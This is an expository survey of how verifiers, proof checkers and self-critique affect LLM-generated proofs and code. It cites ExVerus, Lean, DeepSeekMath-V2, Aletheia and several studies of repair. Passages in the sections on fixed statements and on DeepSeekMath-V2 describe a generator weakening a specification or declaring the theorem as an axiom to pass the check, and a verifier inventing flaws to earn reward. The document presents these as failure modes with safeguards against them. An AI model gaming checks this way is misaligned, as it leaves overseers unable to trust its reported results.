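A rejected proof can also guide the next attempt. Verus, a program verifier for the language Rust, illustrates how. The programmer states what a function requires and what it must return, and adds annotations that help Verus confirm this. Suppose a function must return n(n + 1)/2, the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. It starts with i and sum at 0, and while i is less than n it adds 1 to i and then adds i to sum. Verus needs two loop invariants, statements that hold before the loop and after every pass:

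sum = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n

Both invariants hold at the start. If the first holds before a pass, the pass changes sum to i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the first invariant still holds for the new value of i. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. The second invariant rules out values above n, so i must equal n, and sum has the required value.

When a language model proposes invariants, Verus often rejects them with a message such as "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body". The message doesn't show whether the invariant is false or merely too weak to prove. In one example, a program that finds the largest number in an array, Verus turned the proof into a 7,083-line query for a logic solver, which returned "unknown" and a 3,130-line log.

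Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, replace such output with a small concrete case. A failed proof obligation has the form "if A holds, then C must hold", so a counterexample is a set of values for which A is true and C is false. After a failure, their system works as follows:

1. The model writes a short script that asks a constraint solver for such values. It may simplify the problem, for instance by assuming that the array has only two elements.
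2. If the error concerns an invariant, a program inserts the values into a copy of the loop body and has Verus check the invariants before and after one pass. This discards counterexamples that don't reproduce the failure.
3. The model judges whether the real program could reach that state. If it could, the invariant is false and the model replaces it. Otherwise the invariant is too weak, and the model strengthens it.
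4. The model writes several candidate repairs. For invariant errors, the system keeps the one that rules out the most validated counterexamples, and starts again if Verus still rejects the proof.

In one task, the proof included the invariant sum[0] ≤ i, where sum[0] is the first element of an array. Verus reported that the invariant failed before the loop, and the solver gave the counterexample i = 0 and sum[0] = 1. This case is possible because the array can hold any value until the first pass resets it. The model therefore limited the invariant to i > 0, and Verus accepted the proof. AutoVerus, an earlier system that relies on error messages and handwritten repair strategies, had failed 16 times to fix the same error.

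A mistaken counterexample may waste a round, but it can't cause a false acceptance, because Verus still checks the complete proof. The loop can therefore use suggestions from an unreliable model, as long as the final check is reliable.

The table compares the full system with a simpler loop that shows the model only its failed proof and the error message. The middle version shows it counterexamples without validating them and asks for a direct fix. The figures are percentages of tasks proved, averaged over five language models:

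| Benchmark | Tasks | Error message only | Unvalidated counterexamples | Full ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 67 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| VerusBench | 146 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| HumanEval | 68 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| LCBench | 28 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 17.1 |

The full system gained about 4 to 8 percentage points over error messages. Counterexamples alone accounted for most of the gain on DafnyBench but for little or none elsewhere. The rest came from validating the counterexamples, matching the repair to the type of error and choosing among candidates. The full system wrote five candidates in each round, so part of its advantage may come from having more attempts. The paper's headline figure of 38% more tasks than the previous best system is a relative gain over AutoVerus, which was built for an older version of Verus and performs worse on the current one.

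Counterexamples also helped in choosing among repairs. Yang and colleagues took 187 nearly correct proofs, each with one faulty invariant, and allowed a single round of repair. With one counterexample per proof, Verus accepted 71% of the candidate repairs that ruled out the counterexample and 25% of those that did not.

### Why the statement must stay fixed

All of this requires that the generator cannot change what the verifier checks. If it could edit the specification of the summing function, it could replace "returns n(n + 1)/2" with "returns a number that is at least 0". Verus would then accept the function without any invariant about the sum, and its verdict would be correct for the new specification.

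A generator can also take a shortcut by relying on unproved assumptions. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that the rest of a file still compiles. It also lets a user declare an axiom, a statement Lean accepts without proof. A generator could declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

A checker on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, guards against both. It takes one file of target statements, with "sorry" in place of each missing proof, and a second file that must supply the proofs. The program compares the two files, has the kernel recheck every declaration, and rejects any theorem that relies on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

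A strict ban on further axioms can rule out a new proof that depends on an established result too hard to formalise. In an online discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) accepts that an axiom might stand in for such a result, but warns that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Rute also describes a subtler problem, where the assumptions placed before a theorem contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is valid but worthless. Banning axioms doesn't prevent this, because the assumptions are part of the theorem's statement.

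### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even when the statement is fixed and the proof is flawless, the statement may not match the original claim. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false, and so can't be proved, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A statement that was too weak would be more dangerous. If it had covered only n = 4, a case that Fermat proved, Lean would have accepted a proof of much less than the full theorem.

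An expert can spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. *Xena* reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. According to the post, the best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof succeeds, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

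This problem arose on a large scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematics problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The post stresses that such checks were unfinished and gives no reason to expect them to fail.

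OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. None of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign, so formal proof prevents this kind of error. However, three withdrawals caused by a single error can't show how much more reliable the manuscripts with Lean code are.

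A Lean proof can also settle a famous question without covering everything in the accompanying papers. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere. Lean accepted a proof that one such space has a different smooth structure from the sphere's, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out, the manuscripts go further than the Lean proof and include the result that there are infinitely many such spaces.

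*Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate the comparison between a claim and its formal version. One agent translates the theorem into Lean. After Lean checks that the translation is well formed, the agent reviews whether it preserves the original's assumptions, its conclusion, and the range and order of its "for every" and "there exists" clauses. The agent also reads the full text of any new definitions. If it finds a discrepancy, it revises the translation and repeats both checks. The main statement is fixed and work on the proof begins only after the translation passes both.

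Other agents break the proof into smaller claims, and Lean must confirm that these together imply the larger one. Because reviewing the meaning of every small claim would take too much work, the agents request a review only when a definition or assumption is unclear. At the end, an independent kernel checks that the proof establishes the fixed statement, and another agent compares the proof with the original argument.

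In a test of the translation step on 143 theorems from theoretical computer science, Lean accepted 97% of the translations when the system ran on the model GLM-5.3 and 99% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only 57% and 62% were also faithful to the original theorem. Claude Code, the strongest general-purpose tool in the comparison, reached 41% and 29% with the same two models.

An LLM judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, decided which translations were faithful, so these figures depend on the weakest tool in the ordering. The benchmark's own, stricter method searches for a proof that a translation and a reference version are equivalent. Chen and colleagues didn't use it because, for theorems this difficult, the search can run out of time even when the translation is correct. Turing Agent's review had presumably passed many of the translations that the judge rejected, which suggests that models often disagree about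 what a formal statement means.

The researchers also used the system to complete Lean proofs that OpenAI's collection had left unfinished. One proof, which required 108 auxiliary claims, bounds the variation in the point at which a random logic puzzle becomes unsolvable. Another appears under a heading that describes a result for "every positive characteristic", meaning number systems in which adding together a certain prime number of 1s gives 0. The theorem that Lean accepted is for characteristic zero, which includes the ordinary rational numbers. Chen and colleagues state this, but a reader who saw only the heading and the fact that Lean had accepted the proof would be wrong about which theorem it proves.

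## Tool checks compared with a model's own criticism

A compiler or proof checker gives the model information it did not have when it wrote the draft. A model that reviews its own draft without a tool gets no new information, so the review helps only if the model judges drafts better than it writes them. Reports from 2023, including those on Self-Refine and Reflexion, suggested that models could do this. Researchers who re-examined the experiments found that much of the improvement came from another source.

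### How the right answer got into the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again in the light of the review. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). In one version, the loop compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

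| Model | Questions | First answer | Correct answer stops the loop | Model decides (two rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

If the loop stops when the model's answer matches the known correct answer, the model never revises an answer that is already right. Accuracy therefore can't fall, and the model gets another try at every question it got wrong. Some earlier studies used this rule, including Reflexion in its experiments on HotpotQA. However, the rule requires having the correct answer in advance, in which case the model isn't needed.

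Without that protection, the models replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems, and when it changed one, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The wording of the review prompt affected the results, but none of the three versions improved accuracy. Llama-2, an open model, fell from 62.0% on GSM8K to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90% or 91%, a loss of at most three problems out of 200. The evidence of serious harm therefore comes mainly from the weaker models, while the stronger ones mostly failed to improve.

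Some earlier gains also came from a poor first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence using given words, and the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. Self-Refine had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1.

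Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not solve the problem either. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% using nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. On general tasks, they found no major study in which a prompted model improved its own answers under fair conditions. By "fair" they mean that the loop has no access to the correct answer and that the first draft is as good as the available resources allow. A system that searches the web only during revision doesn't meet the second condition, because it could have searched before writing the first draft. Such a system may still be useful, but its improvement doesn't show that the model can correct its best work.

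The survey identifies three circumstances in which correction does work:

- A reliable outside source supplies the feedback, as a code interpreter does for programs.
- Developers have trained the model to give feedback, often with more than 100,000 examples.
- The answer splits into parts that are easier to check than to produce. If the task is to name politicians born in New York, for instance, the model can check each name separately.

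Kamoi and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is producing the feedback, since models generally revise well when the feedback is reliable.

### GPT-4 with and without an outside verifier

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, separated the jobs of guessing, judging and criticising. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and problems that a program can check exactly:

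- In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one solution is 1 × 1 × 4 × 6.
- Graph colouring is the problem described earlier, here with 100 small graphs.
- In Blocksworld, the solver plans a series of moves that rearranges a set of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same structure but disguises the names, so that an action might be called "succumb" and require "pain".

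All of these problems have many possible answers. But on a multiple-choice question with n options, a solver that never repeats an answer reaches the right one after at most n − 1 rejections, so a loop can look like reasoning when it is only eliminating options. This may explain part of GPT-3.5's large gain on CommonSenseQA when the loop stopped at the correct answer.

In each round, GPT-4 proposed a solution and a verifier judged it. After a rejection, the next prompt contained every earlier attempt and the feedback on it, for up to 15 rounds. The verifier was either GPT-4 itself or a sound program. The program's feedback was the bare fact that the answer was wrong, the first error, or every error. Stechly and colleagues also tried resampling until the program accepted an answer. The last row of the table is a majority vote, with no verifier. The figures are percentages of 100 problems solved:

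| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 judges and criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Program reports only "wrong" | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Program reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Program reports every error | – | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Resampling, up to 15 attempts | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
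| Resampling, up to 25 attempts | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-criticism lowered the score everywhere except in Blocksworld. GPT-4's error rates as a verifier explain much of the pattern:

| Task | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 87.0% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 72.4% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
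| Blocksworld | 71.8% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 79.6% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

The first column is misleading on its own because most of the answers in the test were wrong. A verifier that rejected every answer would have been right 76.4% of the time in graph colouring and 79.4% in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 rejected almost every answer on these two tasks, including 113 of 118 correct colourings, which the loop then replaced with worse ones until it ran out of rounds. In Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognised most correct plans, self-criticism helped.

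GPT-4's comments were unreliable too. When it judged correct Game of 24 expressions, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted 79.1%, so it sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still rejected the answer.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Their figures support this for graph colouring, where the level of feedback changed the result by at most four problems out of 100. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. A precise error message probably helps more when it identifies one faulty step in an otherwise sound plan than when fixing one conflict in a colouring creates another.

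### Giving the verdict to outside verifiers

The paper recommends LLM-Modulo, a design that Kambhampati and colleagues had proposed earlier. The language model suggests solutions, and outside verifiers decide whether any is good enough. For a Blocksworld plan, the verifier is an established program that carries out the moves one by one and checks that each is allowed and that the last one reaches the goal.

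Few real tasks have a single program that can check everything. Stechly and colleagues therefore expect practical systems to use several partial critics, each judging the criteria it has access to, and to accept a solution only when the critics agree.

The case for LLM-Modulo rested on GPT-4's measured weakness as a verifier, which a better model might not share, and on a theory about language models in general. Stechly and colleagues suspect that a model answers by retrieving something close to what it saw in training. If so, checking need not be easier for it than solving, even on problems where checking is easier for a conventional program. Developers have since trained models to check their own work, and those models test both the measurement and the theory.

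### Training a model on its own mistakes

An early success was SCoRe, a method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and is adjusted to favour those that earn a higher reward. After this training, the model's second answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first, with no outside feedback.

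The untrained model fixed 9.5% of its wrong answers on a second attempt, and the trained one fixed 14.5%. Training had a larger effect on the rate of changes from right to wrong, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. SCoRe had mainly taught the model to leave correct answers alone. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, access to the correct answer had kept the loop from changing answers that were already right.

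Training the model on ready-made pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well as SCoRe for repairing a fixed collection of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at correcting its own programs. A model apparently has to practise on its own mistakes, which change as it learns.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the check on the verifier

SCoRe used problems whose answers are easy to check. Proofs are harder to check because an invalid argument can reach a true conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to reach correct final answers often judged invalid proofs to be valid, even when the flaws were obvious. They therefore trained a verifier for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language.

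Mathematicians scored a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier had to list the flaws in each proof and predict the score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ the verifier's, the basic reward for a properly formatted report was:

1 − |s′ − s|

This leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, a verifier can earn the full reward by giving it 0 and describing a flaw that isn't there. In a repair loop, that report would send the generator off to fix an imaginary problem. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a second model that judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Its rating m, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward:

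(1 − |s′ − s|) × m

With this change, the verifier earns little or no reward for a correct score if it supports that score with an invented flaw. The average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so part of the rise may reflect the verifier adapting to the meta-verifier.

The generator needed separate training. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded it for both the proof and the assessment. Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score, and m is the quality of its self-assessment:

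reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The generator scores higher for accurately reporting a proof's flaws than for overlooking them, and highest for fixing them. A worthless proof scores 0 if the generator rates it perfect and 0.24 if the generator describes its flaws accurately. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the labelling of new proofs. The system ran many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier vote on the flaws they reported. If the vote upheld none of the flaws, the proof received a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. The procedure can't catch a flaw that every analysis misses, and the next verifier would then be trained to treat the flawed proof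 as correct.

For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the reported flaws, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that it usually identified the real flaws in the proofs it could not complete.

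Special training of this kind turned out not to be essential. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang built a checking and revising loop from prompts alone. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the loop solved five of the six IMO problems, and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes this as well above what the same models achieved without it. Similar prompts had made GPT-4's answers worse in 2023. Developers had since trained the newer models extensively to reason through hard problems, which seems to have improved their checking as well as their answers.

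### Aletheia

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that extends this approach to research mathematics. Aletheia is built on the Gemini Deep Think model. One component writes a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. The process repeats until the checker approves a proof or the system reaches its limit. All the components use a Gemini model and work in ordinary mathematical language.

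The checker sees the finished proof without the long reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that this separation helped the model recognise flaws it had missed while writing. Their two possible explanations are that training rewards a model for guessing or bluffing, and that the long reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look more likely than it is.

Aletheia scored 93% on 30 olympiad-level problems, higher than Deep Think alone, which used the same underlying model and more computation. On a set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues consider the missing answers an advantage because they suspect that many mathematicians with little time for checking would accept fewer solutions if those solutions were more reliable.

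Open research problems were a harder test of the checker. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The checker passed 212 solutions, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them:

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
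|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős meant | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The filter was still useful, because it left the mathematicians with fewer than a third of the problems to examine. But more than two thirds of the solutions it passed were wrong, and nobody measured how many correct ones it had rejected. Many of the 50 solutions in the middle row depended on a legitimate but unintended reading of a technical term, and Lean would also have accepted a formal proof of that reading.

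A newer version did better two months later on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran the system with two Gemini models. It offered solutions to the same six problems with both models and none to the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six solutions correct with the first model and five with the second, although two of the seven experts on one problem disagreed. The reported total of six solved problems counts the better solution to each problem, as chosen by people.

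One of the failures shows how an error can survive repeated review. The first version's solution to problem 7 relied on the claim that if a symmetry swaps all the points of a space in pairs, the space's Euler characteristic (a number that summarises its shape) must be even. A finite set must have an even number of members if they all pair off, but the general claim requires finiteness assumptions that the proof never justified. Aletheia's checker passed the proof. A final review by Deep Think then rated it "fixable" and produced a revised version, which the experts found critically flawed. The official comments on the problem mention the same fallacy, so it is apparently an easy mistake to make.

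### Errors that the generator and the verifier share

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) gives more direct evidence of which flaws a model misses. Sun collected 21 proofs of FirstProof problems that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. A language model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made false claims about subjects unfamiliar to the model and presented them in a rigorous and plausible form.

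Sun then had the model expand every step and support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation. This version rejected all 10 invalid proofs but also failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones. One of these three relied on an assumption that specialists take for granted, and the model refused to supply it. The stricter procedure exposed gaps in the model's knowledge but did not fill them, so it replaced false acceptances with false rejections. The sample of 21 proofs is too small to estimate the error rates precisely.

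The old negative result combined two problems. The first, a tendency to abandon correct answers, occurred mainly in the prompted models of 2023. SCoRe nearly eliminated it through training, and by 2025 even prompted loops were producing large gains on olympiad problems. These results also count against the theory that language models can't benefit from checking being easier than generating an answer. The second problem is that a verifier can't correct a mistake it would make itself. Better training makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't remove their cause.

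Repeating the check doesn't solve this second problem. If a verifier misses a flaw 90% of the time, but at random, the chance that the flaw survives 64 independent checks is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier accepts a false theorem that the proof relies on, all 64 checks may pass. Using a different model helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ, and models often make the same mistakes, as a later section describes.

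An outside source can reduce a model's errors if the model uses it properly. Without web search, the model behind Aletheia often cited papers that don't exist. After Feng and colleagues trained it to search, made-up citations became much rarer, but it still attributed results to real papers that don't contain them. In one case it credited a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, where the result does not appear.

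Research systems now differ in how much they rely on a model's verdict. According to Chen and colleagues, the mathematical agents Danus and Ansatz accept intermediate claims after a language model reviews them. AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, verifies every proof by computer instead. AlphaProof Nexus therefore keeps the central rule of LLM-Modulo for the final verdict, but a trained model can still find and repair most of the faults before then. Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on the system, notes that arguments in natural language still need human experts to check them.

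## Revising from feedback compared with trying again

A repair loop gives the generator feedback on its drafts, but it also gives the generator more attempts. Extra attempts raise the success rate even if the feedback is worthless. If a fresh draft passes with probability p, the probability that at least one of k independent drafts passes is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent draft passes with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one passes is 30% for one draft and 83% for five. A repair loop that solved 70% of such tasks in five rounds would beat a single draft but solve fewer than five fresh drafts would. A fair test therefore gives both methods the same number of attempts and the same verifier.

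Revising from feedback can improve on a model's first attempt but do worse than trying again from scratch, so the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small code model solved 56.6% of a set of tasks with its first programs and 68.8% after up to eight repairs based on test output. But it solved 74.9% when each retry started again from the original task, with no information about the failure.

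### Repair on an equal budget

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made the first careful comparison of this kind in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* Their loop generates several independent programs and runs the tests on each. For every program that fails, the model explains the failure and writes a repaired version, once or several times. They count ten first drafts with one repair each as 20 programs and compare them with 20 fresh ones.

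One study tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on problems from APPS, which range from introductory exercises to competition problems. For GPT-4 on APPS, ten first drafts with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh drafts, but two first drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh drafts. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems. With small budgets, repair brought little or no benefit for any of the models.

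Generating more first drafts raises the chance that one is close to correct, while most attempts to repair a badly wrong draft fail. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict when repair would work better than trying again, because tasks whose drafts are easy to repair are also easy to solve from scratch.

The main weakness was the model's explanation of the fault. When a stronger model wrote the explanations, the weaker model's repairs beat both fresh drafts and repairs based on its own explanations at every budget. In a small study, 16 people explained the faults in 40 programs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time when it used the human explanations and 33.3% of the time when it used its own. In a quick reading, 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations were judged plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human ones.

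### Which draft to repair

A loop can also mix the two methods, but it then needs a rule for choosing which draft, if any, to revise at each attempt. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe this choice in *Code Repair with LLMs Gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. Exploiting means repairing the program that passes the most tests, and exploring means repairing a program that has been repaired fewer times. Resampling is the extreme form of exploring, since it ignores every existing draft.

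Tang and colleagues use Thompson sampling, a rule that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. The loop estimates how likely each program is to lead to a solution. The estimate is higher for programs that pass more tests and falls after each failed repair. The loop therefore makes most of its early repair attempts on a program that passes nine tests out of ten, but tries others if those attempts fail. On competition programming, visual puzzles and the search for loop invariants, this method solved more problems with fewer calls to the model. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) presents a later system that also uses the content of each proposed edit to decide which one to pursue.

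A language model might make this trade-off unaided. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model approximates Thompson sampling when its prompt contains earlier attempts and their test results, because its training data includes many failed attempts followed by a solution. The paper supports this only indirectly, by reporting that the programs stayed diverse from round to round. Exact Thompson sampling would never repeat a failed program, but small models often produce near-copies of programs that failed.

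### Four kinds of retry

Verma used three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. If a model's first program failed, it had up to eight retries. Every retry prompt contained the original task. The table shows what else it contained and the percentage of tasks solved:

| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
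|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt only, no retries) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing (resampling) | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and its test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The notice is a placebo because it shows the model its failed program without any information about the fault. Real test output, which gave the failing input with the expected and actual results, improved on the placebo by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points. None of these differences is statistically significant, but 378 tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit.

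Showing the failed program lowered scores in the two smaller models. The placebo scored 6.1 points lower than fresh drafts at 1.5B and 6.9 points lower at 3B. At 7B, the differences were not significant. The written diagnosis scored highest at that size, by 0.8 points, but the model produced 2.5 times as much text as with resampling.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, meaning that a model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying another approach. When the prompt included the failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh drafts. These small edits usually weren't enough to fix the program. Asking for a diagnosis first reduced the share of near-copies by about a third. Prompt length doesn't seem to explain the harm, since adding two solved examples from other tasks made no significant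 difference.

The loss at 1.5B was about the same when Verma ran the model at higher numerical precision. A loss also appeared in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the placebo lowered scores by 13.8 points at 1.3B and 4.5 points at 6.7B. Across all six configurations, models that solved fewer tasks at first lost more (a correlation of 0.96). Verma attributes this to weaker models anchoring on worse drafts.

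This pattern arises partly because a model that fails more tasks has more retries in which to lose ground. Dividing the loss by the share of tasks that needed a retry gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, 11% for DeepSeek's 6.7B model and 7% for Qwen's 7B model. By this measure, anchoring did less harm only in the two largest models. Those are still tiny by 2026 standards, and the tasks were short Python functions. Verma expects the penalty to disappear not far above 7B.

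İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that test results mattered more in models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study used 290 cases in which a model had already failed eight times, and allowed each method four attempts:

| Retry prompt | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Task only (resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and real test results | 26 |
| Test results without the program | 15 |
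| Failed program and generic remarks | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

Real test results offset the harm of showing the failed program, but they did no better than a fresh draft. In a separate sample of 60 cases, generic remarks did slightly better than real results, so the advantage of real results over generic remarks is not secure. The two leading methods had only six solved cases in common. That small overlap is not in itself a good reason to combine them, because two runs of resampling would also have solved partly different cases.

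### Repair with larger models

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, reports better results for repair. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to four repairs per task, each based on the latest program and its error message. Every model improved on its first drafts, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. These gains include the benefit of extra attempts. For four models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh drafts on HumanEval. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

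| Model | First draft | Up to four repairs | Five fresh drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 |

The largest difference between the two methods is six problems out of 164. When Arimbur reran Llama 3.3 70B with the same repair prompt for another experiment, the model scored 87.8% after two repairs instead of 90.9%, a difference of five problems. The advantage of repair is therefore no larger than the variation one might expect between runs.

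Arimbur's comparison also varies both the feedback and the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Arimbur used 0 for repair, so that the model always chose the most likely word, and 0.8 for fresh drafts, which would otherwise have been almost identical. Arimbur acknowledges that the results may reflect the feedback, the temperature or both. Verma used 0.8 for every retry, so can separate the value of feedback from that of another attempt, but only in small models. Arimbur's study shows that repair beats a single draft in larger models and roughly matches resampling, but it doesn't show why. The two studies' findings are compatible, since the penalty in Verma's experiment shrank as models improved, and only the weakest of Arimbur's four models did worse with repair.

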